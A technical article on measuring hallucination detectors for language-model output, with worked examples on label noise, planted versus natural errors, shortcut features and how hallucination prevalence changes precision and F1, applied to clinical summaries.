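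Missing labels can also make a detector's F1 too low. Suppose a test has 25 labelled errors and a detector flags 50 spans. Twenty match the labels, so precision is 0.40, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.53. A review then finds 35 more errors, which brings the gold set to 60, and 20 of the detector's apparent false positives are among them. Precision doubles to 0.80, recall falls to 0.67 and F1 rises to 0.73. For a second detector that flagged only 25 spans, matching 20 of the old labels and 2 of the new ones, F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.52.

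| | Eager detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged spans | 50 | 25 |
| Correct under the 25 old labels | 20 | 20 |
| F1, old labels | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Correct under the 60 new labels | 40 | 22 |
| F1, new labels | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The ranking reverses although neither detector changed. By the formula for F1, adding labels raises a detector's score only if the share of newly found errors it had already flagged is more than half its old F1. The eager detector needed 27% and had flagged 57% (20 of 35), so its F1 rose. The cautious one needed 40% and had flagged 6%, so its F1 fell. LettuceDetect's F1 also fell, because it needed about 40% and had flagged about 20% of the answers newly labelled as hallucinated.

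RAGTruth's original labels remain in use. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to score single tokens, and uses its question-answering part to do so. Anyone publishing an F1 on RAGTruth should therefore say which labels they used.

### Sound sentences marked as errors

*LEMON* (2026) combines the original RAGTruth labels for answers from three language models with labels that the language model Qwen2.5-32B gave to new answers from three others. In a sample of the new labels, the main problem was sound text marked as hallucinated, especially in list-like answers, while clearly missed hallucinations were rare. The benchmark therefore has too few hallucinations marked for the three original models and too many for the three new ones, so a detector's scores on the two halves could differ for that reason alone.

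When annotators wrongly label sound sentences as hallucinated, a detector's measured recall drops little if hallucinations are common but a lot if they are rare. For example, if annotators find every hallucinated sentence but also mark 1% of the sound ones, a perfect detector's measured recall is about 99% when half of all sentences are hallucinated and about 50% when only 1% are.

| Per 10,000 sentences | Prevalence 40% | Prevalence 1.47% |
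|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences, all flagged | 4,000 | 147 |
| Sound sentences wrongly marked | 60 | 99 |
| Gold positives | 4,060 | 246 |
| Recall of the perfect detector | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| F1 of the perfect detector | 0.99 | 0.75 |

At the lower prevalence, 40% of the gold positives are false. The perfect detector doesn't flag them, so they all count as misses, and a detector can score higher only by copying the annotators' mistakes. If p is the prevalence and e is the share of sound sentences that annotators wrongly mark as hallucinated, the perfect detector's F1 is 2p / (2p + e(1 − p)). For that F1 to reach 0.95 at a prevalence of 1.47%, annotators could wrongly mark only about 16 in every 10,000 sound sentences.

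If annotators miss a fifth of the hallucinated sentences and mark no sound ones, a perfect detector has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89 at any prevalence. By contrast, wrongly marking a fixed share of sound sentences lowers its scores more as hallucinations become rarer. When hallucinations are rare, evaluators therefore have more reason to worry about sound sentences marked by mistake than about missed hallucinations.

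### Four kinds of noise in TRIVIA+

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, and the pattern of their mistakes matters as well as the number. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+ by scoring five detectors against the clean test labels and then against four noisy versions of those labels.

The first version replaced the human labels with those of a prompted language model. The second imitated a badly trained annotator by picking an annotator at random and using that person's label wherever it differed from the final one, adding more annotators until the noise reached the intended amount. The third imitated scattered failures of quality control by substituting dissenting labels picked at random from all annotators. The fourth flipped labels at random.

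| F1 measured against | SelfCheckGPT | Prompted judge | Judge with examples | Judge with optimized prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Language model's labels | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| One annotator's dissents | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Scattered dissents | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
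| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

(SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from a language model and checks whether they are consistent with the one under test.)

Using the language model's labels raised every detector's score, two of them by a very large amount. Those two are versions of the prompted judge, which has no score in that row because it would be grading its own verdicts. The judge with examples, for instance, uses the same prompt plus three worked cases, so it repeats most of the judge's mistakes, and the labels count them as correct. Chen and colleagues put the noise at 15% in all four versions, but they also report that the language model's labels were 74.9% accurate, which implies about 25% noise. Either way, an F1 of 0.929 against these labels mostly measures how closely two versions of one model agree.

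Randomly flipping labels made every detector look less accurate than it was, because it turned more correct verdicts into apparent errors than the reverse. The prompted judge, for example, is right on about 75 answers in 100. Flipping 15% of the labels makes about 11 of its correct verdicts look wrong and only 4 of its wrong verdicts look correct, so its accuracy should fall to about 67%. Its measured accuracy was 66%.

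Human dissent affected the scores less. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it falls on hard answers, where detectors err in both directions and the effects cancel out. That explanation fits the labels of single dissenting annotators, which changed no score by more than 0.014, but it fits the scattered dissents less well, since they lowered every score by 0.03 to 0.06. The fine-tuned model also ranked last on the clean labels and first under random flips, although the gaps between detectors are small in both rows.

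### How much annotators disagree

Some of this noise is unavoidable because the task is hard. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.46.

In response, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each sentence in the first round, added two more if the first two disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. They then estimated each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement, removed several weak annotators, and had three annotators label each answer in the remaining two thirds of the data.

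Agreement is lower still when annotators have to mark exact spans. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe Mu-SHROOM, a contest in finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages. At least three people marked each answer, with instructions to highlight as few characters as possible. Agreement is the share of annotators who marked a character, averaged over all the characters that anyone marked. If one annotator marks "5 mg" and two mark "warfarin 5 mg", agreement is 30 marks out of a possible 39, or 0.77, although all three found the same wrong dose.

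On the Mu-SHROOM test sets, annotator agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. English, Spanish and Chinese had the lowest agreement, partly because more people annotated them and a mark made by only one person lowers agreement more in a larger group. Vázquez and colleagues found that agreement rose when they sampled fewer annotators, but group size didn't explain the whole difference. Detectors also scored better on answers where annotators agreed more, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.37 across languages. Annotator disagreement therefore accounts for some of the detectors' apparent errors, though probably not most.

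### Rewriting answers instead of marking them

Annotators may overlook errors when they mark a text, because marking lets them skim it. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct the 150 answers in Mu-SHROOM's Chinese test set, with Google or GPT-4o to help check facts. Four people rewrote each answer, and any text they deleted counted as hallucinated.

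| Hallucinated tokens per answer, by share of annotators who must agree | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking spans | 195 | 87 | 30 |
| Rewriting | 269 | 226 | 157 |

Annotators found 38% more hallucinated text by rewriting than by marking when half of them had to agree, and five times as much when all of them had to agree. Average agreement over all tokens, marked or not, was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking.

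The format may not explain all of the improvement in agreement. The original annotators could consult only Wikipedia, and up to six of them labeled each answer, so unanimity was harder to reach. People also delete text that isn't false. One answer named the wrong film as a director's debut and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The rewriter corrected the title and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of the film first named but no longer relevant. In a sentence-level count, that deletion would wrongly label a true sentence as a hallucination.

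Rewriting is still promising for discharge summaries, since a clinician would correct a draft against the record anyway. The evaluator would need to ask the reason for each edit, so that changes of style or relevance don't count as hallucinations.

### A procedure for checking labels

Two people should label every sentence independently, from written guidelines and without seeing any detector's output. Their knowledge of the subject can affect the labels. In the rewriting experiment, participants from outside computer science deleted about a quarter more text than the computer scientists did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the participants from outside the field knew more about the history and art in the questions. For clinical notes, at least one annotator should be a clinician.

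A third person then adjudicates the sentences on which the first two differ. The evaluator should report agreement before adjudication, and not only as a percentage of all sentences, because two annotators who each mark 1.5% of sentences at random agree on 97% of them. The number of sentences both marked, divided by the number at least one marked, is more informative because it ignores the many sentences that neither marked.

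When hallucinations are rare, someone should also recheck every gold positive, including those both annotators agreed on. In the example with 1.47% prevalence, this means rereading 246 of the 10,000 sentences, which could remove most of the 99 false gold positives.

The last step is to recheck the flags counted as false positives. This finds overlooked errors with little effort, but it favours whichever detector supplied the flags. If reviewers had checked only the eager detector's 30 false positives, they would have found 20 of the 35 missing errors and none of the 15 that the detector missed, and its F1 would have been 0.84 instead of 0.73. Reviewers should therefore check the pooled flags from all the detectors being compared, mixed with a random sample of sentences that no detector flagged, without knowing which are which. The errors found in the random sample give a rough estimate of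 how many remain unlabelled. The evaluator then rescores every detector on the corrected labels and publishes both sets of scores, along with the number of labels changed in each direction.

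## Testing on planted errors or on errors a model really made

An evaluator can avoid much of this labelling by planting the errors, since whoever inserts an error knows which sentence contains it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons for planting them: natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different between models and expensive to label. For example, in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the machine-learning papers they discussed and found only 20 that misreported the paper.

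A third approach, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, falls between planting errors and collecting ones a model really made. For the PsiloQA dataset, for example, a model answered questions without the text it needed. The errors are the model's own, but the dataset overrepresents errors caused by missing text.

A detector can score differently on planted errors than on errors a model really made, for two reasons. Planted errors may be easier to spot, because the planting leaves traces in the text. The mix of error types may also differ from that of real errors, so a type the detector handles badly can be rare in the test but common in practice.

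### The same detectors on planted and natural errors

HaluEval's hallucinated answers are planted. ChatGPT was instructed to write them, and a filtering step then selected among them. *HaluEval* (2023) describes the selected answers as highly similar to the correct ones.

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part and on two sets of natural errors, TRIVIA+ and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, separately on each benchmark's training data. It scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. (Chen and colleagues summarize the natural results as 66–69%, slightly above their own table.)

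Part of this gap exists because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, a larger share than in the other two sets. Recall and the false positive rate are better for comparing the errors themselves, because neither depends directly on that share. Chen and colleagues report precision, recall and accuracy, which are enough to calculate the false positive rate.

| | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
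|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B: F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet: F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Recall | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.821 |
| False positive rate | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Claude, which was not trained on any of these benchmarks, caught only slightly more of the planted errors than of the natural ones, and its false positive rate was similar on all three. The planted errors were much easier to catch only for the model trained on similar ones. That model does much better than Claude on HaluEval but worse on TRIVIA+, so an evaluator using only HaluEval would pick the worse detector for TRIVIA+.

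The fine-tuned model had probably learned how HaluEval's wrong answers are written. Chen and colleagues plotted the answers on a map that places similar texts close together. HaluEval's hallucinated answers formed a separate group, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with the sound answers.

The same concern applies to CuraView, the discharge summary checker. Its fine-tuned versions were trained and tested on errors from the same generator, so some of their advantage over the base model may come from recognizing patterns in that generator's errors.

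### Removing facts from medical conversations

Researchers can also plant an error by editing the source instead of the summary. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started with transcripts of conversations between clinicians and patients, each paired with a clinical note. A language model picked one or more facts from the note and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of them. If the transcript no longer mentions knee pain, for example, "knee pain" in the note becomes unsupported. Medical scribes checked the 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines, or about three lines for every four transcripts.

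To build a test set of errors that models really made, BN and colleagues had four language models summarize conversations, using prompts of varying complexity. Clinical scribes then labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error.

BN and colleagues reported the size of the correlation between a detector's output and the number of errors in a summary, rather than F1. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

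| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE (extracts claims and tests whether the source implies them) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Facts extracted from both texts, matched by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Facts extracted from both texts, matched by BioBERT | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| One prompt asking for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One prompt asking for a list of errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |

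FENICE ranked first of 19 methods on the removed facts and 13th on the natural errors. The two fact-matching methods declined much less, even though BN and colleagues had developed them on the removed facts. Their small declines could be noise, since the standard deviation for the language-model version was 0.11 on the natural set, but FENICE's decline is far too large to be noise.

The sets also differ in what counts as an error. The natural errors include inferences and misunderstandings, whereas removing a fact mainly creates unsupported statements. FENICE may therefore have done worse because the definition was broader, the errors were subtler, or both.

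### Invented facts in CuraView

The mix of error types is a bigger problem in CuraView's planted test. The headline F1 of 0.831 counts only contradictions and leaves out invented facts, which may be the most common errors in practice. Ye and colleagues had Meditron-7B, an open medical language model, write discharge summaries for 25 patients. Their best detector flagged 45 of the 154 sentences and classified 38 of those as invented facts.

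| Type of error | Planted errors in training data | Fine-tuned F1, planted test | Flags in Meditron-7B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 1,692 (42%) | 0.482 | 3 |
| Medication | 939 (23%) | 0.594 | 1 |
| Numerical value | 374 (9%) | 0.600 | 2 |
| Diagnosis | 334 (8%) | 0.278 | 0 |
| Negation | 305 (8%) | 0.154 | 1 |
| Time | 210 (5%) | 0.625 | 0 |
| Invented fact | 188 (5%) | 0.111 | 38 |

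Invented facts made up 84% of the flags in the real summaries but only about 5% of the planted training errors, and they had the lowest F1 of any error type.

The detector may flag more than one in ten invented facts, despite its F1 of 0.111 for that type. No type has an F1 above 0.625, yet the F1 for all contradictions together is 0.831, probably because the scores by type count a flag as correct only if the detector also names the right type. If it flags an invented appendectomy but calls it a diagnosis error, the sentence counts as a hit in the E3+E4 score but a miss in the score for invented facts.

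The overall scores give a rough upper limit on how many invented facts the detector caught under any label. If 15 of every 100 planted errors were invented facts, one of the shares that fits the published scores, the other 85 were contradictions. The detector's recall on all errors was 0.835, so it flagged 83.5 of the 100. Its recall on contradictions was 0.909, so at least 77.3 of the flagged errors were contradictions (0.909 × 85). The detector therefore caught at most 6.2 of the 15 invented facts, or about 41%.

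This matters little for overall recall when invented facts are rare. But if 38 of every 45 errors were invented facts, as among the Meditron-7B flags, overall recall would fall from 0.835 to at most 0.49, even if the detector's recall on each kind of error stayed the same. The 0.49 limit depends on the assumed share of invented facts among the planted errors. If that share were 20%, the detector could have caught up to 54% of the invented facts.

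The Meditron-7B figures are uncertain because they count the detector's flags, which no physician checked. The detector's F1 of 0.111 for naming invented facts on the planted test means that at least one of precision and recall was no higher than 0.111. If precision was that low on the real summaries too, most of the 38 flags were sound sentences or other kinds of error. If recall was that low, the summaries contained many more invented facts than the detector reported. The 84% is a good reason to have clinicians check real summaries for invented facts, but it is a poor estimate of how common they are.

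### Shortcuts in natural data

A detector takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the gold labels but is unrelated to whether the source supports the text. The way HaluEval's planted answers are written is probably one such feature. Natural data can contain such features too.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that the type of task helps predict which answers in RAGTruth contain hallucinations. The dataset covers three tasks. For the language model Llama-2-7B, annotators had marked hallucinations in 86% of the descriptions written from structured data, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the news summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every description and nothing else, without using any of the text.

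The comparison used AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule scored 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses signals from inside the language model as it writes, scored 0.733. SAPLMA, which also uses such signals, scored 0.704.

| ReDeEP on Llama-2-7B's answers | AUC |
|---|---|
| All three tasks together | 0.732 |
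| Questions only | 0.636 |
| News summaries only | 0.577 |
| Descriptions only | 0.395 |

ReDeEP did worse on each task separately than on all of them pooled, and worse than guessing on the descriptions. When the tasks are pooled, a detector can raise its AUC just by giving descriptions higher scores than summaries. A simple classifier could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's internal signals, so the information needed to do this is easy to find. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth also had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, a different question-answering dataset. These detectors use internal signals, so the results don't show that detectors that compare two texts have the same weakness.

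Detectors can also use an answer's length as a shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that a detector that uses only length often matches or beats more sophisticated ones.

When errors are planted in clinical text, the choice of which sentences to alter can give a detector a shortcut. CuraView's generator skips very simple sentences, such as "patient admitted", and purely subjective ones. A detector fine-tuned on its output could learn that such sentences are always free of errors, which isn't true of real summaries.

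Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with naive rules based on features of the training data, and tuning it on one dataset before testing it on another. For discharge summaries, the naive rules could use sentence length, the section of the summary or the presence of a number. Running the detector with a different patient's record is another useful check. If its flags hardly change, it isn't using the record.

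Testing on errors planted by a different language model is a weaker check than testing on errors a model really made. When Lin and colleagues trained detectors on errors planted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This suggests the detectors hadn't just learned Qwen's writing style. But all three models followed the same instructions, which could leave the same traces in the errors they planted.

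### What planted errors are good for

Planted errors are still useful, partly because they come with more detailed labels than evaluators can practically collect for natural errors. *OptArgus* (2026), which detects errors in optimization models written by language models, uses both kinds. Its natural set has 6,292 outputs from 13 language models, each attempting 484 problems. One natural output can contain several errors that affect each other, and similar types are hard to tell apart, so experts judged each output only as a whole. The exact type and location of a planted error are known from the start.

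These labels still need checking. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model may fail to produce the error it was asked for, and that the text meant to be free of errors may contain natural ones. Ye and colleagues compared a sample of CuraView's labels with a manual review and found about 97% agreement.

Planting errors also gives an evaluator enough examples of rare but dangerous ones. Only one of the 45 flags in Meditron-7B's summaries was for a medication error, and none was for a wrong diagnosis. An evaluator could learn almost nothing from those 45 sentences about whether a detector catches a wrong dose. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that training data with only real errors would contain too few high-risk contradictions.

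Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence that planted errors can measure recall. They fine-tuned two detectors on planted errors alone, then tested them on planted errors in reviews from another conference and on that conference's 1,161 real reviews. The false positive rates on the planted test follow from the published accuracy and recall if half of the reviews in that test contained planted errors, as the scores imply.

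| Detector | Recall, planted | Recall, natural | False positive rate, planted | False positive rate, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 1.00 (20 of 20) | 0.13 | 0.22 (252 of 1,141) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.80 (16 of 20) | 0.11 | 0.23 (264 of 1,141) |

The planted test estimated recall fairly well, although it ranked the two detectors in the wrong order. It was much less accurate for false alarms, which were about twice as common on the real reviews. This may be because Lin and colleagues built the planted test from reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper, so its sound reviews were probably cleaner than usual.

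Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate of recall, and human reviewers made them, not a language model. Qwen3-32B already found 19 of the 20 before any fine-tuning, so training on planted errors helped it find only one more. The clearer benefit was a drop in false alarms from 337 to 252.

For discharge summaries, evaluators should use planted errors to measure recall for each type of error, and unaltered summaries from the model in use to measure false alarms. They can weight the recall for each type by how often clinicians find that type in a sample of real summaries. They should report results on planted and natural errors separately, because a pooled score depends on how many of each they included.

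The planted set also needs plenty of unsupported statements. The method used by BN and colleagues suits this well because it changes the record and leaves the wording of the summary intact. For example, removing every mention of a penicillin allergy from the record makes a supported sentence about the allergy unsupported. Someone still has to check that nothing left in the record implies the allergy.

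## Converting precision and F1 to the real rate of hallucination

A detector's precision in use depends on the prevalence of hallucinations as well as on its recall and false positive rate. An evaluator who has measured recall on planted errors and the false positive rate on real summaries therefore still needs the prevalence in real summaries to calculate precision. Planted tests usually contain far more hallucinations than ordinary summaries do. Two formulas convert a score from one prevalence to another, and the conversion can lower an F1 of 0.82 to 0.16.

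### The two formulas

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and f the false positive rate. A share π of all sentences is hallucinated and the detector flags a share R of those, so correct flags make up πR of the text. The other 1 − π is sound and the detector flags a share f of it, so false flags make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

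F1 is twice the correct flags, divided by the flagged sentences plus the hallucinated ones. The flagged sentences are πR + (1 − π)f and the hallucinated ones are π, which gives:

F1 = 2πR / (π(1 + R) + (1 − π)f)

The detector in the 100-sentence example had a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.067. At the example's prevalence of 10%, the formulas give a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.55, matching the values counted from the table. At a prevalence of 1%, the same detector has a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.15.

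Odds are often easier to work with than prevalence. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses r, the number of positives per negative. With false-positive rate f and recall R, a detector raises f / (R × r) false flags per correct flag. If f and R stay the same, halving the odds of a hallucination doubles the false flags a reader has to dismiss for each correct one.

Most papers publish precision and recall but not f. If the test prevalence is known, rearranging the first formula gives f = πR(1 − P) / (P(1 − π)), where P is the published precision. Without the test prevalence, precision and recall can't be converted to a known real rate.

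*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) compares this conversion with the common practice of quoting one precision for every dataset. The same detector ran on three pools of data in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the items were positive. Its average precision was 0.955 on the first two pools and 0.183 on the third. The formula predicted 0.177 for the third pool, but it used the recall measured on that pool, so this was more a check of the formula than a forecast.

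### The score for flagging everything

A detector that flags every sentence has R = 1 and f = 1. Its precision equals the prevalence π, and its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). F1 is therefore 0.67 when 50% of the sentences are hallucinated, 0.57 when 40% are, and 0.03 when 1.47% are.

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, explain why flagging every sentence is the right baseline for F1. If a share π of the sentences are hallucinated, a detector that flags a random share p of all sentences has an F1 of 2pπ / (p + π). This rises with p, so flagging every sentence gives a higher F1 than flagging any smaller share at random.

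The baseline makes scores from different benchmarks easier to read. The table uses the F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report for a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shares are of whole answers, not sentences.

| Benchmark | Hallucinated answers | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of prompted Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 50% | 0.67 | 0.825 |
| Dolly | 45% | 0.62 | 0.651 |
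| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.694 |
| RAGTruth, question answering (test part) | about 18% | 0.31 | 0.617 |

Claude's F1 is higher on Dolly than on RAGTruth. However, flagging everything would give an F1 almost as high as Claude's on Dolly, but only half of Claude's F1 on RAGTruth.

Chen and colleagues give 29.1% as the share of hallucinated answers in RAGTruth's whole question-answering set, but the precision, recall and accuracy of their detectors imply a share of about 18% in the test part. The difference matters for SelfCheckGPT, which had an F1 of 0.34 or 0.35 there, depending on the model behind it. That is well below the baseline of 0.45 for a 29% share, but slightly above the baseline for an 18% share.

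Prevalence can also vary within a benchmark. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models hallucinated on 93% of the science questions, which were written to mislead them, and on 2.5% of the commonsense ones. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.96 on the science questions and 0.05 on the commonsense ones. An average F1 over the two groups would therefore be a poor measure of any detector.

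### How often clinical notes contain hallucinations

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had a language model write notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

Two clinicians from a pool of 50 doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and marked it as hallucinated if the transcript contained no evidence for it. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

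The clinicians found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%, and 84 of them were major. By type, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 were errors of context and 20 were errors about causes. (Asgari and colleagues also counted omissions, which a sentence-by-sentence detector can't flag.)

The definition is broad, so it doesn't explain the low rate. But the rate is an average over very different setups. One experiment with a structured prompt produced 9 hallucinations. Another, in which the model first extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them, produced 54, more than a quarter of the total. With an average of 722 sentences per experiment, those are rates of roughly 1.2% and 7.5%. The experiments also seem to have reused the same 25 transcripts, since the total of 49,590 transcript sentences is exactly 18 times 2,755, so the rate seems to come from only 25 consultations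 despite the large number of sentences.

Other studies report much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and evaluation method. Asgari and colleagues found a rate at the bottom of that range. Ye and colleagues cite work on radiology reports in which about 40% of sentences from high-performing models may have contained hallucinations.

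Precision and F1 measured at 40% prevalence would need no conversion for those radiology reports, but they would need a drastic one for the consultation notes. An evaluator can't determine the real rate from the literature, so clinicians have to label a random sample of what the model in use writes. Until then, it is sensible to convert the scores to several rates, including a low one such as 1.47%.

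### CuraView's F1 at a prevalence of 1.47%

CuraView's best detector, the curated model, has a recall of 0.835 and a precision of 0.812 on contradicted and unsupported sentences together, for an F1 of 0.823. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,103 test sentences were hallucinated. Their generator rewrites 40% of sentences by default, but it first discards sentences that are unsuitable for rewriting. If the 40% applies only to the remaining sentences, and half of the sentences remain, then 20% of all the sentences are hallucinated.

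The published scores set an upper limit on the share of hallucinated sentences in the test set. The question-answering baseline had a recall of 0.850 and a precision of 0.502, so for every 100 hallucinated sentences, it correctly flagged 85 and wrongly flagged about 84 sound ones. The test set must therefore have contained at least 84 sound sentences for every 100 hallucinated ones, so at most 54% of its sentences were hallucinated. The training data can't be used to estimate this share, because they list 4,042 errors for 4,600 examples, a ratio that the limit rules out for the test set.

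The table converts the detector's scores to a prevalence of 1.47% under four assumptions about the test set.

| Assumed share hallucinated in the test | False positive rate | Precision at 1.47% | F1 at 1.47% | Correct flags per 1,000 sentences | False flags per 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.9% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 12 | 127 |
| 30% | 8.3% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12 | 82 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 12 | 48 |
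| 10% | 2.1% | 0.37 | 0.51 | 12 | 21 |

A published F1 of 0.823 is compatible with either 127 or 21 false flags per 1,000 sentences. Also reporting the number of hallucinated sentences in the test set would have shown which figure was correct.

The real prevalence matters as much. With a false positive rate of 12.9%, precision is about 7% at the structured prompt's 1.2% hallucination rate and about 34% at the fact-extraction workflow's 7.5% rate. If the note-writing model hallucinates less, a smaller share of the detector's flags are correct, even though the detector hasn't changed.

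At a hallucination rate of 1.47%, this detector's false positive rate could be no higher than about 1.2% for half of its flags to be correct. Some detectors have a false positive rate this low. On the real peer reviews collected by Lin and colleagues, where 20 of 1,161 reviews (1.7%) contained a hallucination, a prompted Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about 3 false flags, which gave it a precision of about 0.85. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, for a precision of 0.07. Both had high recall, so nearly all of the difference in precision came from their false positive rates.

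A false positive rate of 12.9% also makes the share of flagged sentences a poor estimate of prevalence. At a true rate of 1.47%, CuraView would flag about 14% of sentences. In principle, an evaluator can correct for this by solving for π in the equation flagged share = πR + (1 − π)f, where π is prevalence, R is recall and f is the false positive rate. CuraView flagged 29% of the sentences in Meditron-7B's summaries, which gives a prevalence of 23% if f is 12.9% and 31% if f is 4.8%. If recall on those summaries was only 0.49, the upper estimate of recall for a text full of invented facts, the higher f gives a prevalence of 45%. These estimates are too far apart to replace labels from clinicians.

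### Prevalence can change the ranking

The F1 ranking of the original and curated versions of CuraView's fine-tuned model reverses as contradictions get rarer. On contradictions alone, the curated model has higher recall (0.909 versus 0.748) but lower precision (0.765 versus 0.867). It catches 16 more of every 100 contradicted sentences but raises twice as many false flags per correct flag.

| Share of sentences contradicted | F1, curated | F1, original |
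|---|---|---|
| 40% (assumed test share) | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| 30% | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| 20% | 0.685 | 0.728 |
| 10% | 0.507 | 0.614 |
| 1.47% | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The order flips once the odds of a contradiction fall by a factor of about 1.5. This factor follows from the published recall and precision, whatever share of the test sentences we assume were contradicted. If that share were only 20%, the order would flip at about 14%.

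However, when unsupported sentences also count as hallucinations, the curated model has the highest precision of the four and keeps that lead at every lower prevalence.

F1 generally favors detectors with high recall when hallucinations are common and detectors with a low false positive rate when they are rare. False flags have almost no effect on F1 at very high prevalence, so it approaches 2R / (1 + R). At very low prevalence, they make up most of the denominator and F1 is roughly 2πR / f, so the detector with the highest ratio of R to f ranks first.

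Precision ranks detectors by the ratio of their true-positive rate to their false-positive rate, so the ranking is the same at any prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check whether citations are real, relies on this to apply a ranking from the test set to real use. Precision itself still falls sharply when false citations are rare. If 2% of citations are false, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms. Two DeepSeek models fall below 3% even though they detect at least 89% of the false citations.

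Choosing a detector by precision alone isn't safe either, because a detector can raise its precision by flagging almost nothing. Whether the curated model's extra catches justify its extra false flags depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which neither score measures.

### When recall and the false positive rate change

The conversion assumes that R and f stay the same when prevalence changes. This holds if the new text has the same kinds of hallucinated and sound sentences, and only the ratio of hallucinated to sound sentences differs. A change in the kind of error breaks the assumption for recall, as with CuraView's invented facts.

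Sound text also varies in how hard it is to judge. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of this for detectors of attacks on AI agents. At a prevalence of 2%, one detector's precision was 0.117 when all the negatives were ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 when all were "hard" ones, which are easily mistaken for attacks. With recall held fixed, this implies that the detector flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary ones. In clinical notes, a sentence copied from the record is an easy negative, and a fair inference from a prescription is a hard one. A test set with many inferences will therefore give a worse f than a summary that mostly copies.

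Benchmarks that select for hallucinations can distort f in this way. To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which a large model's answer shared very little wording with the reference answer. This raised the prevalence, but it also removed that model's short, sound answers that simply repeated the reference wording. Converting a TRIVIA+ score to a lower prevalence doesn't account for these missing easy answers.

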